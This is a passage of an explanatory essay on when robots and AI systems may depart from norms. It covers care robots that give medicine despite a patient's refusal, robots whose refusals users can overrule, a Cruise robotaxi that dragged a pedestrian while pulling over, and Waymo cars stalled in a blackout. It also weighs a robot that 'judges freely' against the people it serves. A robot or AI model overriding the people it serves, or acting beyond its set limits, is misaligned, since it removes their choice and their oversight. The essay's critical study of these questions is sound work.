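However, no single person has all the context. The passenger knows about the pain in his chest but may not have noticed the cyclist ahead. Ben Byford, one of the machine ethicists who replied to the critique, adds that humans often can't react fast enough to make a considered decision, and thinks it may be safer never to hand control of a self-driving car to its occupants at short notice. This objection is strong when the car has half a second to avoid a collision, but much weaker on a 12-minute drive to hospital, where an employee could decide in the first minute and most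 of the possible time savings would remain.

The last argument is that people reasonably disagree about values, and a robot that settles a conflict has to favour some people's values over others'. The Andersons themselves recommend keeping humans involved when people don't agree about the ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of an elderly person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Some people would want the robot to fetch it and others would want it to refuse. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also point out that a machine's consistency is only valuable if we know the right answer in advance, since otherwise it may consistently do the wrong thing.

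Letting the user decide is a good response to disagreement when the user bears most of the consequences, as the wine drinker does, but a poor one when other people bear them. If the passenger decides whether to speed, his view of acceptable risk overrides the views of pedestrians, who may disagree with him just as reasonably.

### Should robots reason about morality at all?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think much of what machine ethicists want is simply safety, which doesn't require machines to reason morally. Engineers fit guards to lawn mowers, for example, and people don't use chainsaws in daycare centres. They also worry that people who leave moral decisions to machines will get worse at making them. They call for a moratorium on commercialising robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, to protect the public while academics study the issues.

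Fabio Fossa replies that designers can't always choose whether to give a machine a moral role. If a task requires moral judgement when a human does it, automating the task gives the machine that role. This seems right in the case of the taxi, where a human driver with a dying passenger has to decide whether to speed. A company that replaces the driver with software either automates that decision or makes it in advance.

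Adam Poulsen proposes a middle course, "limited moral freedom," in which a robot may make ethical decisions only in situations that people have specified beforehand. He would let a care robot adapt its care to each patient's values, but would not give a surgical robot the same freedom, because an ethical decision that interrupted an operation could injure the patient. His co-author Alan Winfield studies ethical machines as a scientific question and doubts that using them in the real world is wise.

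The two sides are therefore closer than they appear. Suppose a care robot is allowed to enter a normally off-limits kitchen when a sensor detects smoke. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could call this a safety feature, while Poulsen could call it limited moral freedom. They would disagree more about a robot with wider freedom to weigh norms itself, though Poulsen would have doubts about it too.

### Deciding before the patient refuses

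People can also settle a conflict before it happens. In Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, a care robot offers a patient medicine, and the patient refuses it. The robot can either respect the refusal, which may harm the patient, or ignore it to prevent the harm. The paper states that people such as doctors, nurses, carers and patients make the moral choice, and the robot only carries it out.

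To organise these choices, Townsend and colleagues use a decision ladder, a diagram that psychologists developed to describe how people make decisions at work. One side goes up from a signal to an understanding of the situation, and the other goes down from a goal to an action. For the care robot, it works roughly like this:

1. A timer goes off, and the robot tells the patient that the medicine is due.
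2. The patient refuses. The robot checks whether the medicine is critical to the patient's health and how urgent it is.
3. At the top of the ladder, someone has to choose between respecting the patient's autonomy and preventing harm. People have already done this for each type of case.
4. The robot goes down the other side, turning their choice into a task and then into particular movements.

Engineers then write the choices as rules of the form "when A then B unless C". The example has four outcomes:

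| Medicine | Circumstances | What the robot does after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, such as an asthma inhaler | Needed at once | Gives it and calls for support within a minute |
| Critical, such as an antibiotic | Can wait | Gives it and calls for support within two hours |
| Not critical, such as a vitamin | Fewer than ten refusals | Doesn't give it, and counts the refusal |
| Not critical | Ten refusals | Calls for support and resets the count |

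This scheme lets people discuss the choice calmly. Townsend and colleagues suggest that people choose rules from behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", as if they didn't know what position they would occupy. A nurse, for example, would have to consider that she might be the patient. The rules are also easy to inspect, and a hospital could change one without retraining the robot.

But the scheme takes the decision away from the human user. The patient is awake and has said no, and the robot gives the critical medicine anyway because other people decided it should. In many countries, a competent adult may refuse even life-saving treatment. None of the four rules takes the patient's competence into account, although the paper mentions that a real robot might have to assess a user's cognitive state. Someone could add "unless the patient understands the consequences of refusing", but the robot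 would then have to judge whether the patient does, which is much harder than judging whether a medicine is an inhaler or a vitamin.

Turning a choice into code can also change it. The two-hour rule is described as covering critical medicines of moderate or low urgency, but the code applies it only to those of low urgency, so the robot would give a moderately urgent medicine within a minute. This is a small slip in an illustration, but with a real patient, a robot could end up enforcing a rule nobody had chosen.

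Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee that people will think of every "unless". They also leave collecting the views of real doctors and patients to future work, so the four rules are illustrations, and doctors and patients might choose differently.

### A refusal that the user can overrule

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues leave more to the person on the spot. When a user gives a command, the robot can check whether it is feasible, safe, compatible with its norms and efficient. If it refuses, it has to give reasons. In some cases the user can then force it to comply by accepting liability, as with the illegal U-turn on the way to hospital, but must also show that they have the authority to do so. Their proposal sorts refusals like this:

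| Why the robot refuses | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| It can't do the task | No |
| The task is unsafe for the user | Yes |
| It is unsafe for the surroundings | No |
| It is unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical | Yes |
| It is antisocial | Yes |
| It is illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

The user and the surroundings are treated differently because a user can consent to a risk to himself, but people nearby can't accept or reject it in the same way. For example, a passenger may insist on going home instead of to hospital, but may not make the taxi drive through a crowd. A sick passenger may also order the taxi to take a shortcut across a field, even if this would damage the taxi. The paper notes that this raises the question of who has the right to damage it.

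The row for illegal commands is harder to defend. It lets the passenger force the U-turn, but traffic law forbids some U-turns because they endanger other people, so the same manoeuvre seems to belong in two rows with opposite answers.

One could reply that the taxi checks safety before legality, so the passenger can force a U-turn that is merely illegal because the road is empty, but not one that is unsafe for the surroundings because traffic is coming. This fits the U-turn quite well, but only because a U-turn can be almost harmless on an empty road. Driving at 80 through a town always adds some risk for people nearby. If any added risk makes a command unsafe, the passenger can never order the taxi to speed there, even to save his own life. Otherwise, somebody still has to decide how much added risk is too much.

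The row for unethical commands has a worse problem. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant refuses to write phishing emails and send them to a database of people. Under the table, the user can overrule this refusal by accepting liability. The emails put no one in physical danger, but the victims could lose their savings, and they have consented no more than the pedestrians have. The rule that a user may not impose danger on others would have to cover other serious harms too.

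Accepting liability also does nothing to prevent an injury; it only settles who pays for it. A taxi passenger with severe chest pains may agree to anything, and may not have the money to compensate anyone. When the robot refuses on ethical or legal grounds, the scheme calls for a structured dialogue in which the user contests its reasons. That would be sensible for a dispute about a U-turn to save time, but a passenger who can barely speak would struggle to argue.

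The scheme appears in a short position paper that presents it as a sketch for future work. Its requirement that a robot give reasons seems worth keeping even if the table is changed or dropped. A passenger can respond much better to the taxi's refusal if they know it refused because it detected a cyclist.

### When the user is not the one at risk

Belloni and colleagues describe a drone that is about to crash and can reach only a small village or an outpost where the operator's relatives are. The operator can choose the site, let the drone choose, or overrule the drone's choice. Belloni and colleagues ask whether the drone should ever be able to take authority from the operator, but don't answer the question.

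The operator is a poor judge here because he has a conflict of interest, even though he is human, accountable and probably well informed. We would not let a magistrate decide a case between her own children and a stranger, and a passenger who decides whether a taxi should speed to save his life is in the same position.

Who should decide whether to break a norm may depend on whom it protects. The rule that keeps a care robot out of the kitchen protects the owner from tripping over it, so the owner should be able to suspend the rule. The rule about painkillers protects patients partly from their own judgement, so a patient's request isn't enough and the supervisor should decide. The speed limit protects the public, so someone who acts for the public should decide when it may be broken. The passenger can still say how he feels and where he wants to go.

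Pedestrians can't be consulted while a taxi approaches, so in practice somebody has to represent them. An employee of the taxi company is easy to reach, but her employer wants to please passengers. The council could deal with this by setting the conditions under which she may give approval and checking her decisions later. She would then apply the council's judgement to a particular passenger, which is a more limited job than deciding how much risk the public should bear.

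### A council of stakeholders

Another approach is to represent every stakeholder in the robot's software. *The Jiminy Advisor*, by Liao, Pardo and colleagues, describes a program named after Jiminy Cricket, Pinocchio's conscience. The stakeholders could include the manufacturer, the legal system, the user and people who share a space with the robot. They can't all be available whenever a conflict arises, so each supplies a set of norms in advance. The program combines these norms with the facts to build arguments for and against each action. One argument can defeat another, and the program looks for consistent sets of arguments that can withstand the arguments against them. If two such sets require incompatible actions, there is a dilemma.

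The program can look for a way out at four levels:

1. It examines each stakeholder's arguments separately.
2. It puts all the arguments together, in case some of them defeat others.
3. It pools the norms themselves, so that one stakeholder's norm can supply a premise for another's.
4. It applies rules about which stakeholder takes priority in which circumstances.

The main example is a smart speaker in Norway that picks up information about a threat to many lives. Under its user's norms, the speaker should protect privacy and also report grave dangers. The manufacturer wants it to collect data without permission when it detects such a danger. The manufacturer must legally comply with the law in general and, if it does business in Norway, with European data protection rules.

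The first two levels don't resolve the conflict, and the third makes it worse. Under the manufacturer's norms, being registered in Norway counts as doing business there. Combined with the law's norm, this produces a new argument against collecting the data. At the fourth level, one priority rule puts the law above the user when there is a threat, and another puts the law above the manufacturer when the speaker collects data. The legal argument now defeats the privacy argument, which was the only obstacle to the user's other norm, about reporting dangers. The speaker therefore reports the threat and complies with data protection law.

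The taxi's conflict would probably also reach the fourth level. The council's norm supports driving at 50, the passenger's supports driving faster, and neither defeats the other. The outcome would then depend on the priority rules, which Liao and colleagues assume someone has already supplied. One possible rule they mention is that the law overrides the other stakeholders when a situation threatens life. That rule would keep the taxi at 50 because its passenger might die, while a different rule would let it speed. The program can show exactly where the stakeholders disagree, but someone still has to choose whose norm takes priority.

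Pooling norms can also create permissions that a stakeholder never intended. Suppose the council lets emergency vehicles speed, and the taxi company adds a norm that any taxi with a sick passenger counts as an emergency vehicle. Together, these norms let the taxi speed, which the council never intended. Liao and colleagues note that stakeholders in sensitive applications might agree to stop at an earlier level, partly to prevent their norms from being combined with a rival's judgements. The council would be wise to insist on this, or at least to define "emergency vehicle" itself.

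Computing time is also a problem, because the number of possible sets of arguments can grow exponentially from one level to the next. For self-driving vehicles, the paper suggests that the program start at the first level and keep improving its recommendation until a deadline. But if the deadline is short, the program might never reach the priority rules, which are most likely to settle the taxi's conflict.

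### What AI developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses a similar question for general-purpose AI. It asks the models to keep a strong preference for conventional, expected behaviour. A model that disagrees with a request should raise concerns, ask for clarification or decline, rather than take drastic action on its own. Anthropic's reasons would also apply to many robots. A model may have little information about the wider situation, someone may be deceiving it, and many copies of it may make the same mistake. Under the constitution, a model should preferably raise its concerns before starting a task, because stopping halfway can do more harm than finishing or never starting.

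Anthropic's guidelines for Claude include an exception, written in advance, for danger to life. A business that builds a product on Claude can restrict what the model talks about, but the model should still direct users to emergency services or give them basic safety information when a life is at risk. The exception allows only a small action, and using it by mistake does little harm. If a cooking assistant wrongly concludes that somebody is choking, the user reads an emergency number they didn't need.

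The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec limit a model to goals that follow from its instructions and from the document itself. They say that the model should not make itself an enforcer of law or morality. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for teenage users, which include urging teenagers to contact emergency services or crisis support when there are signs of imminent danger.

A taxi that followed rules like these would presumably call an ambulance, tell the company's staff and keep to 50 unless someone with the authority told it otherwise. That is a reasonable default while nobody knows how well such models judge emergencies, but it depends on the staff being willing to disagree with the machine.

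### Do people correct robots?

A human check could be very valuable. In the earlier example of a million taxi trips, the poor detector led to 95 justified overrides and about 5,000 unjustified ones, and speeding caused more deaths than it prevented. Suppose an employee reviews every alarm and rejects 90% of the false ones and 5% of the real ones. That leaves about 90 justified overrides and 500 unjustified ones. With the same crash risk as before, speeding now prevents about four deaths and causes half a death on average. But if the employee approves whatever the taxi recommends, the check makes no difference.

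Some evidence suggests that people defer to robots in this way. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, had a robot lead volunteers to a meeting room. For half of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. After the volunteers had shut the meeting room door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and an alarm went off. When the volunteers came out, the robot was pointing towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. They could have left by the marked door they had come in by, but all 26 followed the robot, including those who had just seen it get lost.

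This was not necessarily foolish, since the robot had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side and a reasonable person might assume that it had information about the fire. The follow-up tests are more worrying, though they involved only a few people each. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still didn't leave the way they had come in. In the same group's earlier on-screen simulations, people had stopped trusting a robot after it made mistakes. The smoke and the alarm may explain the difference, so surveys and simulations could be a poor guide to what people do in a real emergency.

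A later study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), found deference in a different task. People identified targets in simulated drone strikes, and a robot or other artificial agent then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their initial judgement in more than half of the cases. The study didn't directly replicate the fire experiment, and nobody was in real danger.

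These results weaken the case for any scheme in which the robot recommends an override and a person merely confirms it. They also apply to refusals, since a passenger with the right to overrule a taxi may accept a bad reason for staying at 50 because it comes from the taxi. The company could reduce the problem by having the employee look at the passenger and record her own judgement before she sees the taxi's, although people in the drone study often abandoned a judgement they had already made. It could also occasionally send her staged false alarms and check how many she approves.

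## What should a robot do when no human can answer in time?

A robot that refers conflicts between norms to people depends on somebody answering, which is less likely in an emergency. A passenger may be unconscious or too frightened to think. A storm that causes an accident may also take down the phone network, and the staff who normally answer may be handling requests from a hundred other robots. So a company can't assume that its usual response times will hold in a life-threatening emergency.

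A human can decide only if the response time is shorter than the decision time. The decision time is how long the robot has before an answer stops mattering, and the response time is how long it takes to reach someone, explain the situation and get an answer. A remote employee has no time to help just before a collision but does during the 12-minute drive to hospital, although the answer becomes less useful the later it comes. If an employee approves a speed of 80 after one minute, the taxi still saves about 4.1 of the possible 4.5 minutes. After six minutes it can save only about half of the 4.5 minutes, and after 12 it has already arrived.

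The response time can also rise quickly. Suppose a taxi company has ten remote assistants who each need 30 seconds to deal with a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal evening, ten requests come in each minute and hardly any cars wait. If a blackout raises this to 40, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes it holds 300 requests, and a car that joins it then will wait 15 minutes for an answer, though the company's average response time for the year would barely change.

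### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's cars ran into this problem on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. The cars are supposed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car first sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but requests for confirmation spiked and a backlog formed.

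According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, and some cars stood at junctions until an employee answered. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates how often a car was waiting for confirmation. A hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

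The city's account is more alarming. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way to a call and delayed it by 40 minutes. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew heading to a working fire. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The mayor contacted Waymo directly. Some trouble began well before the surge in requests. Firefighters had to move a Waymo out of the way at the burning substation soon after 2:20 pm. The city concedes that it can't easily separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout.

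Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He seems right about the staffing, but the cars' instructions also had a gap. According to Waymo's filing, a car waits until somebody deals with its request, and the filing doesn't mention when the car should do something else. The traffic code would have let the cars take their turn and go, but the company's own rule kept them there. A car stopped in front of an ambulance had a strong reason to break that rule.

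Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. Staff can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces requests. At the hearing in March 2026, the company also described extra training for its hotline staff and a way to rank problems by urgency. It wouldn't say how many remote operators it has for each car.

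The state also changed its rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, report immobilised cars and meet new standards for remote staff. The 30-second limit would have helped the dispatcher on hold, but it doesn't cover a car's request to an employee. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants companies to have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

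Waymo's changes mostly reduce how often a car needs a human, which works for a problem engineers now know about. They would help less in an earthquake, which could block the streets and cut the cars' connection to the staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December blackout also hit mobile networks, although Waymo's own explanation is that its staff were overloaded.

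### The Cruise collision

A robot that can't get an answer from a human in time can do serious harm by moving out of the way. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

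Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the timing from the investigators' reports:

| Seconds after the taxi hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1.78 | The taxi stopped |
| 1.83 | It set off again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected to its video and sound, while it was still moving |
| 8.8 | It stopped for good |

The taxi waited a twentieth of a second for its staff, who needed a few seconds to connect and presumably a few more to understand what they were seeing. It had time to wait much longer, and a short delay would have done almost no harm.

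Cruise had designed the pull-over manoeuvre as a fallback to make collisions less dangerous. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between pulling over and staying put according to the type of collision. It classified this one as a side impact and pulled over. With the company's update, the taxi would have stayed where it was. Cruise estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 to 100 million miles. Engineers call the aim of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term only describes a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A stop can meet that definition even if another option would be safer.

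Koopman suspects that complaints about stranded robotaxis may have encouraged designs that get the cars out of the road quickly. He thinks a brief wait for remote help is justified after a collision, regardless of public pressure to keep traffic flowing. In the blackout, the opposite mistake caused the harm, because cars stood still for minutes when taking their turn would often have been fairly safe. A fixed fallback such as "when in doubt, stop" or "clear the road" would therefore be wrong in one of these cases. Designers have to compare the harm that waiting and moving would each cause, and how long it would last.

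Calling for help is a safer fallback than either, and a robot can do it while it waits. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors contacted emergency services, though a bystander did about two minutes after the crash.

### Writing the exception beforehand

People can try to decide beforehand what a robot should do in an emergency when nobody can answer in time. One method uses SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they put into practice. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes how to turn broad principles such as dignity and autonomy into rules for one particular robot, with help from the people it affects. Each rule has the same "when A then B unless C" form as the rules for patients who refuse medicine. The "unless" part is called a "defeater".

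Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, show what can go wrong with such rules. Their example is a prototype care robot for someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Two of its rules say, in plain words:

1. When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
2. When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent. In that case, do not call for 4 minutes.

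Both rules look sensible. The first protects life, and the second prevents an unwanted ambulance call when someone has slipped but feels fine. But they conflict if the user falls at 7:00 and doesn't agree to a call, and the smoke alarm sounds at 7:01. The first rule then requires a call by 7:03, while the second forbids one until 7:04, so the robot has to break one of them.

People could easily miss this when reading the rules one at a time, so the researchers use software to look for it. The software translates each rule into a process algebra, a notation for the sequences of events that a system allows, in which an event called "tock" marks each unit of time. A model checker then explores these sequences for each pair of rules and reports a conflict if no robot could always obey both.

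Calinescu and colleagues propose cutting the ban on calling to one minute. After a fall at 7:00 and an alarm at 7:01, the robot can then obey both rules by calling before 7:03. (Their text gives the original ban as three minutes and their table as four, but either length produces the conflict if the alarm follows soon enough.)

This repair also shortens the ban when there is no smoke, so if a user slips and refuses help, the rule now protects that refusal for only a minute. Adding smoke to the conditions that lift the ban would be more precise. The paper gives the smoke alarm priority when it describes how the robot would apply its rules, but the revised rule doesn't include that priority.

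A second tool found a worse problem. It translates the whole set of rules into logic and checks whether the robot can still do what people want it for. Under the second rule, a missing "yes" counts as a "no". An unconscious person can't say yes, so the robot would hold back from calling for the user who needs help most. The revised rule forbids a call only if the user is responsive and doesn't assent:

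| User on the floor | Original rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Responds but doesn't agree | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| Doesn't respond | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

The robot now has to tell whether the user is responsive. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that it ask "Are you okay?" and use deep-learning software to check for a response. Like the emergency detectors discussed earlier, this check will make mistakes. A deaf user may not hear the question, which would lead to an unnecessary call. Mistaking a voice on the television for the user's is more serious, because the rule then forbids a call for a minute and never requires one afterwards. Someone with a head injury might also clearly refuse help without understanding the danger.

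The same methods can check whether a robot's design is fast enough. In one design, the robot kept fetching ingredients for dinner after the user fell. The software produced a sequence of events in which five minutes passed before the call, but the rule allows only four.

### What the checking cannot find

None of these tools can find a case that nobody has described. They work from a list of events and measurements, and the list in the published example includes a smoke alarm but no gas leak or dead phone line. If the line is dead, the robot can follow every rule and still reach nobody. The second tool found the case of the unconscious user only because somebody had also written down what people wanted the robot to do, so the tool could compare the rules with that.

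Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and quote Alan Turing, who doubted that any set of rules could cover every conceivable circumstance. The software also can't determine whether one minute is the right length for the ban, because that depends on how much a person's refusal should count. Townsend and colleagues accept that more discussion may only sharpen such a disagreement.

### Four policies for one fall

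Suppose the care robot's user is lying unresponsive on the floor, the smoke alarm is sounding, and the carer isn't answering. The robot has a norm against calling emergency support without the user's assent. It could follow at least four policies.

| Policy | What the robot does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the norm | Doesn't call | The user dies because they couldn't say yes |
| Stop and wait | Keeps asking the user and ringing the carer | Neither of them ever answers |
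| Use a standing permission | Calls, because people have allowed it to when there is smoke or no response | A faulty sensor sets it off, or the danger isn't on the list |
| Judge freely | Weighs the signs and does what seems best | It judges badly, in ways that people couldn't predict |

Keeping the norm is clearly wrong here, although it would be right if the user were awake, unhurt and didn't want another ambulance. Waiting for a human to answer is better only if there is a deadline. Someone must then decide what the robot does when the deadline passes, so waiting only postpones the choice between the other three policies. Waymo's cars seem to have had no fallback for when an answer didn't come in time.

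The standing permission works in this case because both triggers are present. It would fail if carbon monoxide had left the user confused but able to mumble "no", since neither trigger covers that. It would also fail if the robot misread the situation, as the Cruise taxi did when it used a response its designers had prepared for a different kind of collision.

A robot free to use its own judgement might notice that its user was becoming confused and call for help anyway. But it could also overrule a user who is well, reasoning that people who fall tend to play down their injuries, or ignore the smoke alarm because it usually means burnt toast. With good enough judgement, this policy would do better than any list, but nobody has shown that a care robot has such judgement. Its mistakes would also be hard to anticipate because its builders wouldn't know which signs it would rely on.

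The standing permission seems best for the user's fall, mainly because an unnecessary phone call does little harm. The case for permission would be weaker if the robot were going to give the user a drug or drag them out of the flat.

### What a standing permission should specify

A permission worded only as "in an emergency, do what is necessary" leaves the robot free to use its own judgment. A narrower permission should specify seven things. The table's second column gives a possible version for the care robot, and the third distinguishes what people have tried from what they have only proposed.

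| Item | Possible version for the care robot | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Named norm | No call to emergency support without assent | Tested by formal checking of the prototype's rules |
| Trigger | Smoke, or no response to two questions, and no answer from the carer within 20 seconds | Smoke and fall rules checked formally; this combination is only proposed |
| Limit on departure | One call giving the address and the reason, with no video | Tested in service on fighter jets; only proposed here |
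| Duration | Until a person takes over | Time limits checked formally; this end point is only proposed |
| Announcement | Tells the user aloud and messages the carer | Used by an aircraft's automatic landing system in a real emergency; only proposed here |
| Record | Sensor readings, times and attempts to reach a human | German law requires a partial record for driverless cars, with little experience so far |
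| Later review | Somebody outside the company examines each use | Only proposed for robots, as in the unbuilt architecture for assessing violations |

Formal checking shows whether the rules are consistent, but not whether the robot will recognise a fall in a dark hallway. No published trial seems to have tested a care robot or taxi with all seven items in place.

The trigger needs the most care. It should include a failed attempt to reach a human, because otherwise the robot would bypass people who could have answered. But getting no answer from staff must never be enough by itself. Suppose taxis could speed whenever a passenger seemed ill and no employee had answered within a minute. In the San Francisco blackout, many cars would have gone unanswered at once, so the company would have lost its human check across the city while the traffic lights were out and speeding was especially dangerous.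 People can also block contact deliberately, like the patient who unplugs the router to get a painkiller.

How long the robot should try to reach somebody depends on how soon it must decide. Twenty seconds is probably reasonable when there is smoke, but far too long when a child is reaching for a hot pan.

The record and the review depend on people as well as on the robot. After the Cruise crash, the taxi's data showed that it had dragged the pedestrian, and more than 100 people at the company, including the chief executive, knew this by the time Cruise met with regulators. Yet according to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, two of Cruise's reports to the agency left out the dragging. The company later admitted giving the regulator a false record and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal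 Investigation*.

Waymo's conduct after the blackout was much less serious, but the city still had trouble getting the facts. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. The company published its totals three weeks later, but in February San Francisco still had no access to the detailed reports on where each stop happened and how long it lasted. An authority that lets robots break one of its norms should make access to the records a condition of the permission, so that it doesn't have to ask the operator for them after something goes wrong.
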